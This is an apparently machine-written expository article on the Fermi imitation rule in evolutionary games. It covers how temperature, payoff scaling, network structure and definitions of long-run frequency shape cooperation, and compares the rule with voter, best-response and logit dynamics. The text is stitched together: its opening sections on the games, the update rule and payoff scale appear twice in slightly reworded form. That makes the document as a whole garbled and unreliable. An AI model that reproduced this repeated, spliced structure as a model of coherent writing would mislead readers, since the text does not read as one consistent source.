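# The Fermi imitation rule in evolutionary games: how temperature changes the long-run frequency of cooperation

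## The game, the copying rule and its temperature

Evolutionary game theory studies how a behaviour spreads through a population when its payoff depends on what others do. Its best-known problem is explaining cooperation. A cooperator bears a cost so that someone else benefits, while a defector takes the benefit without bearing a cost. In the simplest models defectors take over, yet cooperation is common in nature, from microbes to people. Models combine a game, which sets the payoffs, with an update rule, which determines how players change strategy in response to them.

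Under the Fermi rule, which physicists, biologists and economists all use, a player compares her payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly with the neighbour's advantage. The temperature K sets how steep this rise is. When K is small, the player almost always copies a neighbour who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less. As K grows, the probability of copying approaches one half in both cases. The long-run frequency of cooperation depends on K, the game, the network of contacts and the definition of "long-run frequency", which varies from paper to paper.

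### The games

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four numbers describe what each of them earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| A defector earns | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The order of the four payoffs determines the kind of dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does, though both players prefer R to P. In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P, so a player does best by choosing the opposite of the partner's move. In the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, so a player does best by matching the partner's move.

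The usual baseline is the replicator equation, which describes an infinite population where everyone meets everyone and a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. It leads to universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006, *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*). In the snowdrift game it leads to a stable mix in which the share of cooperators is (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). The same expression gives the tipping point in the stag hunt, above which cooperation takes over and below which defection does. If the payoffs in each game, ranked from highest to lowest, are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the expression equals one half in both the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

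Much of the theory uses a special case of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player receives b, with b greater than c. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, write it as R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. A player gains c by defecting, whether or not the partner cooperates. Lattice simulations more often follow Martin Nowak and Robert May, who set R = 1 and P = S = 0, leaving T as the only free parameter. That puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Defecting gains T − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, so a result for this game may not hold for the donation game.

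On a graph, each player occupies a node and plays only with her neighbours, the players linked to her. Her payoff is the total from these games. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, and each cooperator next to that defector earns 3R + S. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, also let every player play against herself. With R = 1 and P = 0, self-play gives each cooperator one extra point and each defector none, so their values of T are not directly comparable with those from models without self-play.

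### One update

The standard procedure changes one player at a time. Draw a player at random from the whole population, then draw one of her neighbours, each with equal probability. Add up what each of the two earns from all of their own neighbours and compare the totals. The first player now either takes over the neighbour's strategy or keeps her own. The neighbour changes nothing. The chance that the first player copies is

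probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

or, in terms of the selection intensity β = 1/K,

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[−β (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)]).

The Fermi rule is named after the Fermi distribution in statistical physics, which has the same S-shaped form. In a population of N players, N updates make up one Monte Carlo step, so each player gets one chance to revise on average. In some papers, the second player copies the first if the first does not copy the second. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, show that this doubles the speed without changing the odds of gaining a cooperator rather than losing one.

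Suppose the neighbour earns 1 more than the player, or 1 less. The chances of copying are then as follows.

| K | Neighbour earns 1 more | Neighbour earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The two chances in each row add up to one, and their ratio is exp(1/K), which is about 22,000 to 1 at K = 0.1 but only 1.1 to 1 at K = 10. If the payoffs are equal, the chance of copying is one half at every temperature. K can be read as the width of the range of payoff differences where mistakes are common. A player copies a neighbour who is ahead by K about 73 per cent of the time, and one who is ahead by 5K more than 99 per cent of the time. For differences much smaller than K, the curve is almost straight and the chance is close to 1/2 plus the difference divided by 4K, which is the approximation that high-temperature theory starts from.

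A player decides whether to copy a neighbour by comparing their current payoffs, without considering what the neighbour's strategy would earn in her own position. In the lattice game without self-play, with T = 1.05 and K = 0.4, a single defector among cooperators earns 4.2, while each cooperator next to him earns 3. A cooperator who compares herself with him therefore copies him with probability 0.95. If she does, the two defectors are now neighbours and each earns only 3.15. A cooperator next to one of them still earns 3, so her probability of copying that defector is only 0.59. Defectors lower each other's payoffs as they spread, which is one reason cooperators can survive on a lattice when they cannot in a well-mixed population.

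Under proportional imitation, a stricter rule, a player never copies a neighbour with a lower payoff, and copies one with a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Hauert and Szabó prefer the Fermi rule because proportional imitation has a kink at equal payoffs. They report that the kink hardly affects the average level of cooperation but does affect the fluctuations they wanted to measure, near the point where cooperators die out.

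The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. Szabó and Tőke introduced K "to permit irrational choices". Hauert and Szabó mention both mistakes in decision making and variation in the payoffs, and Traulsen and colleagues suggest that random variation in payoffs might act roughly like a change of temperature. A fitted value of K would therefore not distinguish a careless player from a careful one who perceives payoffs inaccurately.

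### Why K needs a payoff scale

Only the payoff difference divided by K enters the formula, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Altrock and Traulsen state the general version, in which multiplying the payoffs by λ turns β into βλ. Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect, because it cancels in the difference. Traulsen and colleagues chose R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2 for their prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting 2 from each payoff gives the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so the two games are equivalent under the Fermi rule in a population where everyone has the same number of partners.

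When payoffs are summed over neighbours, adding a constant to every entry of the payoff table changes the payoff difference between players with different numbers of neighbours. Adding 1, for example, gives 10 points to a player with ten neighbours and 2 points to a player with two, so the difference shifts by 8. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of temporal and spatial effects, notes this limitation for update rules in general. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) documents the problem for a replicator-type rule and proposes counting only what a player earns above the minimum she could have secured by playing safe. This restores the invariance, but most later work on the Fermi rule keeps the sum and fixes P = 0.

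## The game, the copying rule and its temperature

Evolutionary game theory studies how a behaviour spreads through a population when its payoff depends on what others do. Its best-known problem is explaining cooperation. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff so that someone else benefits, while a defector takes the benefit and gives up nothing. In the simplest models defectors take over, yet cooperation is common in nature, from microbes to people. Models of this problem combine a game, which sets the payoffs, with an update rule, which sets how players change strategy in response.

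Physicists and biologists both use the Fermi rule to model how players update their strategies. A player compares her payoff with that of one randomly chosen neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises smoothly with the neighbour's advantage. The temperature, K, sets how steeply the probability rises. When K is small, the player almost always copies a neighbour who earns more and almost never copies one who earns less. As K grows, the probability of copying approaches one half regardless of the payoffs. The long-run frequency of cooperation depends on K, the game, the network of contacts and how each paper defines "long-run frequency".

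### The games

Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four numbers describe what each of them earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| A defector earns | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The order of the four numbers determines the kind of dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, though both players would rather have R than P. In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P, so the best choice is the opposite of the partner's. In the stag hunt, R > T > P > S, so the best choice is the same as the partner's.

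The usual baseline is the replicator equation, which describes an infinite population where everyone meets everyone and a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. It leads to universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006, *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*). In the snowdrift game it leads to a stable mix in which the share of cooperators is (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). In the stag hunt, the same expression gives the initial share of cooperators above which cooperation takes over and below which defection does. If the payoffs in each game are 4, 3, 2 and 1 from highest to lowest, the expression equals one half in both.

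Much of the theory uses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player receives b, with b greater than c. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, give its payoffs as R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. A player gains exactly c by defecting, whether the partner cooperates or not. Simulations on lattices often follow Martin Nowak and Robert May's convention of setting R = 1 and P = S = 0, which leaves T as the only free parameter. This puts the game on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. A player then gains T − 1 by defecting against a cooperator and nothing by defecting against a defector, so a result for this game need not carry over to the donation game.

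On a graph, each player occupies a node and plays only with her neighbours, the players linked to her. Her payoff is the sum from these games. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, and each cooperator next to that defector earns 3R + S. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) also let every player play against herself. With R = 1 and P = 0, self-play adds one point to each cooperator's payoff and nothing to a defector's, so their values of T are not directly comparable with those from models without self-play.

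### One update

The standard procedure changes one player at a time. Draw a player at random from the whole population, then draw one of her neighbours, each with equal probability. Add up what each of the two earns from all of their own neighbours and compare the totals. The first player now either takes over the neighbour's strategy or keeps her own. The neighbour changes nothing. The chance that the first player copies is

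probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff) / K])

or, in terms of the selection intensity β = 1/K,

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[−β (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)]).

The name comes from the Fermi distribution of statistical physics, which has the same S-shaped form. In a population of N players, N such updates make up one Monte Carlo step, so each player gets one chance to revise on average. In some papers, if the first player does not copy the second, the second copies the first. Altrock and Traulsen (2008) note in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* that this only doubles the rate of change and does not affect the odds of gaining a cooperator rather than losing one.

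Suppose the neighbour earns 1 more than the player, or 1 less. The chances of copying are then as follows.

| K | Neighbour earns 1 more | Neighbour earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The two chances in each row add up to one, and the ratio between them is exp(1/K), which is about 22,000 to 1 at K = 0.1 and 1.1 to 1 at K = 10. If the payoffs are equal, the chance is one half at every temperature. One can read K as the width of the band of payoff differences within which mistakes are common. A player copies a neighbour who is ahead by K about 73 per cent of the time, and one who is ahead by 5K more than 99 per cent of the time. For differences much smaller than K, the curve is almost straight and the chance is close to 1/2 plus the difference divided by 4K, which is the starting approximation for high-temperature theory.

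A player copies a strategy without considering what it will earn in her own position. In the lattice game without self-play, with T = 1.05 and K = 0.4, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4.2 and each cooperator beside him earns 3, so a cooperator who compares her payoff with his copies him with probability 0.95. Once she has copied him, the two defectors are neighbours and each earns only 3.15. A cooperator beside either of them still earns 3 and now copies with a probability of only 0.59. Szabó and Tőke liken the defector's loss to retaliation, although nobody in the model retaliates and he earns less only because his success led a neighbour to copy him.

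Under proportional imitation, one of the stricter copying rules, a player never copies a neighbour who earns less, and copies one who earns more with a probability proportional to how much more the neighbour earns. Hauert and Szabó avoid this rule because the copying probability has a kink where payoffs are equal. They report that the kink hardly affects the average level of cooperation but does affect the fluctuations near the point where cooperators die out, and they wanted to study those fluctuations.

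What the noise represents is not fully settled in the literature. Szabó and Tőke introduced K "to permit irrational choices". Hauert and Szabó mention both mistakes in decision making and variation in payoffs, and Traulsen and colleagues suggest that random variation in payoffs might act roughly like a change of temperature. The value of K alone would therefore not be enough to distinguish a careless player from a careful one whose payoffs fluctuate.

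### Why K needs a payoff scale

Only the payoff difference divided by K enters the formula, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Altrock and Traulsen state the general rule that multiplying the payoffs by λ turns β into βλ. Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect, because it drops out of the difference. Traulsen and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2. Subtracting 2 from each payoff gives the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so the two games are equivalent under the Fermi rule in a population where everyone has the same number of partners.

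The condition about partners matters when players sum their payoffs over different numbers of neighbours. Adding 1 to every entry of the payoff table then gives 10 extra points to a player with ten neighbours and 2 to a player with two, which changes the difference between their payoffs by 8. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of temporal and spatial effects, gives this caveat for update rules in general. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) documents the problem for replicator dynamics and proposes counting only what a player earns above the minimum she would get by playing safe.

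A value of K can be interpreted only relative to the payoff scale, and papers use different scales. Hauert and Szabó divide the donation payoffs by b − c so that R = 1. With b = 5 and c = 1, their K = 0.1 is equivalent to K = 0.4 in the original units. Some papers average payoffs over neighbours instead of adding them. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) takes the average as its main case and treats the sum as a variation, with its own condition for the success of cooperation. On a lattice with four neighbours, switching from sums to averages only rescales the temperature, so K = 0.4 with sums is equivalent to K = 0.1 with averages. On a network where players have different numbers of links, no single rescaling converts between the two, because well-connected players gain most from summing.

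The same problem arises without a network. Traulsen and colleagues sum a player's payoffs against all N − 1 others, whereas Altrock and Traulsen average them, so in a population of 20, β = 0.01 in the first paper corresponds to β = 0.19 in the second. Because the sum grows with N, a fixed β in the first paper also means stronger selection in a larger population.

### Where the rule came from

Models of noisy choice on a lattice came out of economics. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) studied players who interact only with their neighbours and choose partly at random. They follow what game theorists now call the logit rule, under which the odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with the payoff it would earn against the neighbours' current actions. The sequel, *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993), removed the noise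 by having each player choose the best reply. It kept the lattice, with payoffs summed over neighbours and revisions at random moments. In both models, players do not copy their neighbours but consider every available action, including those no neighbour uses.

Copying on lattices goes back to Nowak and May, whose players all switched at the same time to the strategy of the highest earner nearby. Szabó and Tőke instead had one player at a time compare earnings with one random neighbour, and wrote down the formula with K. They chose this rule partly to suit an approximate calculation, run alongside the simulations, that tracks the frequencies of small patterns of neighbouring players.

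Traulsen and colleagues cited both lines of work when they applied the formula to finite populations without a network, using the term "temperature of selection". The standard model for such populations was the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each offspring replaces a random member. Selection in that process is fairly weak even at its maximum, while the Fermi formula allows it to be arbitrarily strong. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) adds that the Fermi formula, unlike the Moran process, yields simple analytical results at any intensity of selection. Both notations are still in use, and Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, use β and note that statistical physicists call its inverse "noise".

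The temperature in the copying rule is less closely tied to physics than its name suggests, so one cannot simply take the frequency of cooperation from the equilibrium formulas of thermodynamics. In the standard model of a magnet at a given temperature, an atomic spin flips with a probability that depends on how much energy the flip would save. Szabó and Fáth prove in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that the logit rule is equivalent to this process whenever a single function, called a potential, tracks every player's gain from switching. The proof does not extend to copying, because a copying player compares payoffs earned in two different places and, as Hauert and Szabó point out, can change only where cooperators and defectors meet.

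### Three meanings of long-run frequency

Players copy only strategies that a neighbour already uses, so nothing can change once everyone cooperates or everyone defects. These two uniform populations are called absorbing states. At any temperature above zero, a finite connected population eventually reaches one of them, so the long-run frequency of cooperation in a single population is, strictly speaking, either 0 or 1. But the wait grows very rapidly with population size, as Szabó and Fáth stress, and for a large population it can be too long to simulate. Researchers have therefore measured different quantities.

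Theorists who study small populations or weak selection usually compute the fixation probability, the chance that cooperators take over from a given start. In a population without a network, if payoffs have no effect, i cooperators among N players take over with probability i/N, so a single cooperator has a chance of 1/N. A fixation probability of 0.3 means that three runs in ten end with only cooperators. The frequency of cooperation is then 30 per cent only as an average over many runs.

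Researchers who simulate large lattices usually report the level around which the share of cooperators fluctuates during long-lived coexistence, before any takeover. Hauert and Szabó let the population settle, then averaged over 10,000 to a million Monte Carlo steps, with between 160,000 and a million players. They used the larger systems close to the extinction threshold, where a small population can lose its last cooperators by chance and give a false zero. Whether the coexistence level is the natural quantity to report can depend on the temperature. Wang and colleagues show this on a lattice of 100 by 100 players with T = 1.7, R = 1 and P = S = 0, though they use death-birth updating, in which all neighbours of a vacant site compete to fill it, rather than the Fermi rule. The population quickly became uniform at β = 0.01 but kept fluctuating at β = 0.1.

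A third quantity comes from adding mutation, a change of strategy that a player does not copy from anyone. Uniform populations then no longer last for ever, and the share of cooperators averaged over a very long time no longer depends on the start. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, accept only this as a well-defined long-run abundance for the Fermi rule. If mutation is very rare, the average takes a simple form. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that the population spends almost all its time in uniform states, and that with two strategies and equal mutation rates the share of time in full cooperation is

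ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D),

where ρ_C is the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors and ρ_D the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. The mutation rates matter even in the limit. If defectors turn into cooperators by mutation twice as often as the reverse, ρ_C counts double.

These quantities can differ widely for the same game at the same temperature. In the prisoner's dilemma of Traulsen and colleagues, with 20 players and β = 0.01, their fixation formula gives cooperation an 11 per cent chance of taking over from a start with ten cooperators and a 0.4 per cent chance from a start with one. Under rare, unbiased mutation, the population spends 1.8 per cent of its time in full cooperation. The gap is wider still in the snowdrift game. With 20 players and β = 0.1, selection pulls the population towards nine cooperators and eleven defectors, yet cooperators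 take over in only about 2 per cent of runs for a wide range of starting mixes.

Mutation counts as rare only if the population has time to become uniform again before the next mutant appears. On a large lattice where cooperators and defectors coexist for longer than any simulation runs, no mutation rate of practical interest is that low. With a little mutation, the time-averaged frequency of cooperation would then lie near the coexistence level, and the ratio of fixation probabilities would predict it poorly.

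## What the rule becomes at zero and at infinite temperature

As K grows without limit, the payoff difference divided by K shrinks to zero, so the probability that a player copies the neighbour it has drawn approaches 1/2 in every game. In the voter model, a random player always adopts the state of a random neighbour. Copying only half the time adds updates in which the player keeps its strategy, so the population passes through the same states with the same probabilities as in the voter model but takes twice as long on average.

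The voter model is older than the Fermi rule. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) credits Clifford and Sudbury with first studying it, in 1973, as a model of competing species, and Holley and Liggett with naming it in 1975. It became popular because it is one of the few processes of its kind that can be solved exactly on lattices of any dimension. High-temperature theory starts from this solution and treats the effect of payoffs as a small disturbance.

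### Who takes over when payoffs do not matter

Let x_i be 1 if player i cooperates and 0 if she defects, and let k_i be her number of neighbours. In one update she gets the chance to revise with probability 1/N, draws each particular neighbour j with probability 1/k_i, and copies with probability 1/2. The expected change in x_i is therefore

1/(2N k_i) × the sum of (x_j − x_i) over her neighbours j.

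Multiplying by k_i removes the 1/k_i. Now add up the result over all players. A link between i and j contributes x_j − x_i from one end and x_i − x_j from the other, so the total is zero. This means that the weighted frequency of cooperators

ω = (sum of k_i x_i) / (sum of k_i)

stays constant on average, although it drifts up or down in any single run. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, read the fixation probability directly from this. A finite connected population ends with ω equal to either 1 or 0. Since the average over many runs still equals the starting value, cooperators take over with a probability of exactly ω at the start.

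If everyone has the same number of neighbours, ω is the ordinary frequency, and a population that starts with 30 per cent cooperators ends in full cooperation in 30 per cent of runs. On other graphs, the chance also depends on where the cooperators are. Sood and colleagues give the example of a star, in which N outer players are linked only to a central hub. The hub has as many links as all the outer players together, so a single cooperator takes over with probability 1/2 if it is at the hub and 1/(2N) if it is at an outer position. The average over all N + 1 positions is 1/(N + 1). Wang and colleagues report that, on any network, a single cooperator in a random position takes over with probability one over the population size.

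The weighting by number of neighbours depends on the order of the draws. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, found that the ordinary frequency stays constant on average when one draws a link and lets one end copy the other, but not when one draws a player and then a neighbour. At infinite temperature, it also stays constant in the variant of the Fermi rule where the second player copies the first if the first does not copy the second, because each is then equally likely to copy the other. On the star, this variant lowers the chance that the hub's strategy takes over from 1/2 to 1/(N + 1). On a network with hubs, the variant therefore changes each strategy's chance of taking over as well as how quickly one does.

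### How long the drift lasts

On a complete graph, where everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, Sood and colleagues calculate that a voter model with a starting frequency ρ becomes uniform after an average of

N [ρ ln(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln(1/(1 − ρ))]

From an even start, the voter model takes about 0.69N Monte Carlo steps on average until everyone has the same strategy. The Fermi rule at infinite temperature takes twice as long, about 1.39N steps, because a player copies the other's strategy with probability 1/2. From a single cooperator, the voter model takes only about ln N steps on average, because cooperation usually disappears quickly. In the rare runs where cooperation takes over, it needs about N steps.

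The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) and Redner's *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) describe how this time grows with population size on other graphs. In the last three rows of the table, the share of players with k links falls as k to the power −ν.

| Graph | Time to uniformity grows as |
|---|---|
| Complete graph | N |
| One-dimensional lattice | N² |
| Two-dimensional lattice | N ln N |
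| Lattice of three or more dimensions | N |
| Power-law network, ν above 3 | N |
| Power-law network, ν between 2 and 3 | N to the power 2(ν − 2)/(ν − 1) |
| Power-law network, ν below 2 | does not grow |

On an infinite lattice of one or two dimensions, regions of a single strategy keep growing without limit. In three or more dimensions they do not, and *Statistical physics of social dynamics* reports that the two states coexist indefinitely. A finite population always becomes uniform eventually, but this may take longer than a simulation runs. For a square lattice of 160,000 players, the smallest size that Hauert and Szabó used, N ln N is about 1.9 million. A run of 10,000 steps at a very high temperature could therefore end with both strategies present even though payoffs did not help sustain either.

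Hubs make the population become uniform sooner, because many players with few links copy the same few hubs and so do not drift independently. Redner shows that a network with unequal numbers of links behaves like a complete graph with a smaller effective population, equal to N times the square of the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number. In one simulation he used 200,000 players with ν = 2.5 and gave the well-connected players one state and the rest the other. The frequencies in the two groups converged within about two steps, then drifted together until the population became uniform after 1,742 steps. A complete graph of that size would take about 139,000 steps from an even start.

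### Zero temperature: copying anyone who earns more

As K approaches zero, the chance of copying goes to 1 if the neighbour earns more and to 0 if the neighbour earns less. It stays at 1/2 if they earn the same. *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2013) describes this limit as copying only when the neighbour has earned more, which leaves out the 1/2 chance of copying at a tie. This rarely matters, because copying a player with the same strategy changes nothing, and in the lattice game with four neighbours, R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector can earn the same amount only at T = 1.5.

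Some randomness remains even without ties, because chance still determines who revises and which neighbour she draws. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) point out in *Universality of weak selection* that in a population without a network, if players never copy anyone who earns less, the direction of change is certain and only the waiting times are random. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors then always take over. In a snowdrift game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and 20 players, the number of cooperators can only rise when it is below nine and only fall when it is above nine, so a mixed population never becomes uniform. A finite population is guaranteed to become uniform eventually only above zero temperature.

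Nowak and May's players also never copy a worse-paid neighbour, but they compare all their neighbours and copy the one who earns most, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose that cooperators fill one half of a square lattice, defectors fill the other half, and T = 1.1. One defector at the straight border has just switched to cooperation. She earns 1 from the cooperator behind her, who earns 4. The defectors on either side of her earn 2.2 each, and the one in front earns 1.1. Under Nowak and May's rule, she copies the cooperator behind her and keeps cooperating. Under the Fermi rule at zero temperature, she picks one neighbour at random. Three of the four are better-paid defectors, so she returns to defection with probability 3/4.

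Simulations by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, suggest that such differences together affect cooperation. They compared copying the best-paid neighbour with proportional imitation. Under proportional imitation, as under the Fermi rule at zero temperature, a player picks one neighbour at random and never copies one who earns less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lattices they tried helped cooperators substantially only when players copied the best-paid neighbour. Nowak and May's results are therefore a poor guide to what the Fermi rule does at low temperature.

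### Why cold copying is not best response

A player who follows best response chooses the action that would pay her most against her neighbours' current actions. Some papers equate this with the zero-temperature limit of the Fermi rule. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), for example, states that the limit of infinite β gives "the best-response dynamic". Traulsen and colleagues call this limit imitation dynamics, which is more accurate. The error matters little in a large population without a network, as long as both strategies are present, because everyone faces the same mix of partners and the better-paid strategy is therefore also the better reply.

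The mistake matters more on a graph, because a copying player chooses only among strategies that neighbors are using and judges them by what they earn other players, whereas under best response even an extinct strategy can return. Foster and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling an update rule extrinsic if players respond to the payoffs others are earning now, and intrinsic if a player compares her current payoff with what she might earn or with a level she aspires to.

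In the prisoner's dilemma, best response leads everyone to defect once each player has revised, on any graph. When players copy at zero temperature instead, cooperators can survive. Suppose there are two groups of five players. Everyone is linked to everyone else in their own group, and a single bridge links one member of the first group to one member of the second. The first group cooperates, the second defects, and the game is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The cooperator at the bridge earns 4 × 2 − 5 × 1 = 3, while the defector at the other end earns 2, all from her. She would earn 8 by defecting, but she never copies him because he earns less than she does. He may copy her, but he then earns −3 while the others in his group earn 2 each. None of them copies him, and he returns to defecting as soon as he draws one of them. The first group therefore cooperates forever. On regular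 lattices, whether cooperators survive in the zero-temperature limit depends on the lattice.

Roca and colleagues also simulated best response on lattices and on random, small-world and scale-free networks, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The type of network made almost no difference, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not survive on any of the networks. They contrast this with copying rules, for which the network usually matters a great deal.

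Zero-temperature imitation and best response also differ in the snowdrift game, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. On a square lattice with four neighbours, a chessboard of alternating cooperators and defectors is stable under best response, because every player is already doing the opposite of all her neighbours, so half the population keeps cooperating. Under zero-temperature imitation, the first cooperator to revise becomes a defector, because each cooperator on the chessboard earns 4S and each defector earns 4T. With T = 1.7, R = 1, S = 0.3 and P = 0, an isolated cooperator earns 1.2, while a defector next to her earns at least 1.7. No defector therefore ever copies a cooperator, and the cooperators disappear one by one.

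These differences help explain two apparently conflicting results on the snowdrift game. Both studies set R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, where r is the ratio of cost to benefit. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation and reported that a lattice reduces cooperation. A year later Sysi-Aho and coworkers repeated the study with best response and found that cooperators survived even when r was very high. Roca and colleagues reproduced both results on a lattice with eight neighbours per player.

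Best response is so favourable to cooperation when r is high because a player with no cooperating neighbours does better by cooperating, however close r is to 1. With eight neighbours, cooperating is the better reply if fewer than 8(1 − r) of them cooperate. Once nobody wants to change, every defector therefore has at least one cooperating neighbour, and since each cooperator has only eight neighbours, at least one player in nine cooperates. Without a network the frequency would be 1 − r, which is close to zero when r is close to 1. Because the number of cooperating neighbours is a whole number, the frequency of cooperation on the lattice falls in steps as r rises, and at low r these steps can leave it below the level without a network. Over the whole range of snowdrift games that Roca and colleagues tried, average cooperation was about the same with and without the lattice.

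Recent work is consistent with this. In *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas*, Takesue (2026) notes that copying sustains cooperation through large clusters, while best response mixes cooperators and defectors in chessboard-like patterns. Takesue then added a third option to the snowdrift game, with a payoff that does not depend on the partner. Under noisy best response, small neighbourhoods often hindered cooperation, whereas in an earlier simulation with copying, networks helped cooperators survive.

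### The donation game under logit response

Logit response is the noisy version of best response that Blume studied. In the donation game it has a simple exact solution. Suppose that n of a player's k neighbours cooperate. She earns nb − kc if she cooperates and nb if she defects. The difference is kc whatever n is, so she cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(kc/K)).

Neither the benefit b nor the neighbours' behaviour affects this probability. It rises smoothly from 0 towards 1/2 as K increases. With four neighbours and c = 1, it is 0.018 at K = 1, 0.27 at K = 4 and 0.40 at K = 10. Once everyone has revised, the players' choices are independent of each other. In a population of 10,000 at K = 4, the share of cooperators therefore fluctuates around 27 per cent with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. The fluctuations never stop, because even a player surrounded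 by defectors sometimes cooperates. If players have different numbers of neighbours, those with more cooperate less. At K = 4, a player with two neighbours cooperates 38 per cent of the time and one with ten neighbours only 8 per cent.

Under the Fermi rule, b does matter, because a player with cooperating neighbours earns more, which makes her neighbours more likely to copy her. This lets clusters of cooperators grow, which cannot happen under logit response in this game.

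The two rules also differ at infinite temperature. Under logit response, each player cooperates with probability 1/2 independently of the others, so a population that starts with 10 per cent cooperators moves to about 50 per cent within a few Monte Carlo steps and stays near there. Under the Fermi rule on a lattice, players copy their neighbours at random, so the average frequency of cooperation over many runs remains at 10 per cent, and every run ends at 0 or 100 per cent. If both populations start at 50 per cent, the averages agree, but the logit population stays nearly evenly mixed while the Fermi population becomes uniform.

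### In what sense K is a temperature

Under logit response, K plays the same role as temperature in the standard model of a magnet, the Ising model, in which each site points up or down and interacts with its neighbours. The link is the potential V, which changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff when she switches. In the donation game, V is −c times the total number of neighbours that the cooperators have. The two-strategy games in the payoff table above all have a potential. *Asymmetric games on networks* (2024) gives the strength of the interaction in the equivalent magnet as

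J = (R + P − S − T)/4.

J is positive in the stag hunt, where neighbours tend to match, and negative in the snowdrift game, where they tend to differ. In the donation game J is zero, so *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) describes that game under logit response as a collection of non-interacting spins.

If a switch raises the potential by ΔV, the chance of making it divided by the chance of reversing it is exp(ΔV/K). From this, Szabó and Fáth prove that the long-run probability of each population state is proportional to exp(V/K). This is the Boltzmann distribution with −V as the energy. The population also satisfies detailed balance, which means it makes each change and its reverse equally often over a long time.

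What one would see in a large population can still differ from the Boltzmann distribution. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* reports a simulation of the snowdrift game under logit response on a 10 by 10 lattice, with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5, P = 0 and K = 0.5. The distribution gives equal probability to two chessboard patterns, one with cooperators on the black squares and the other with cooperators on the white squares. The population stayed near one pattern for about 30,000 Monte Carlo steps on average before switching to the other, and this time grew exponentially with the side length of the lattice. A large population could therefore stay near one pattern for longer than anyone could observe, though it would not be in an absorbing state, because every player can still change strategy.

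Under Fermi copying, the two uniform states, all cooperators and all defectors, are absorbing, so all the probability ends up on them. A Boltzmann distribution gives every state a positive probability at any temperature above zero, so Fermi copying cannot lead to one. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, therefore classify such copying models as non-equilibrium systems with no energy function.

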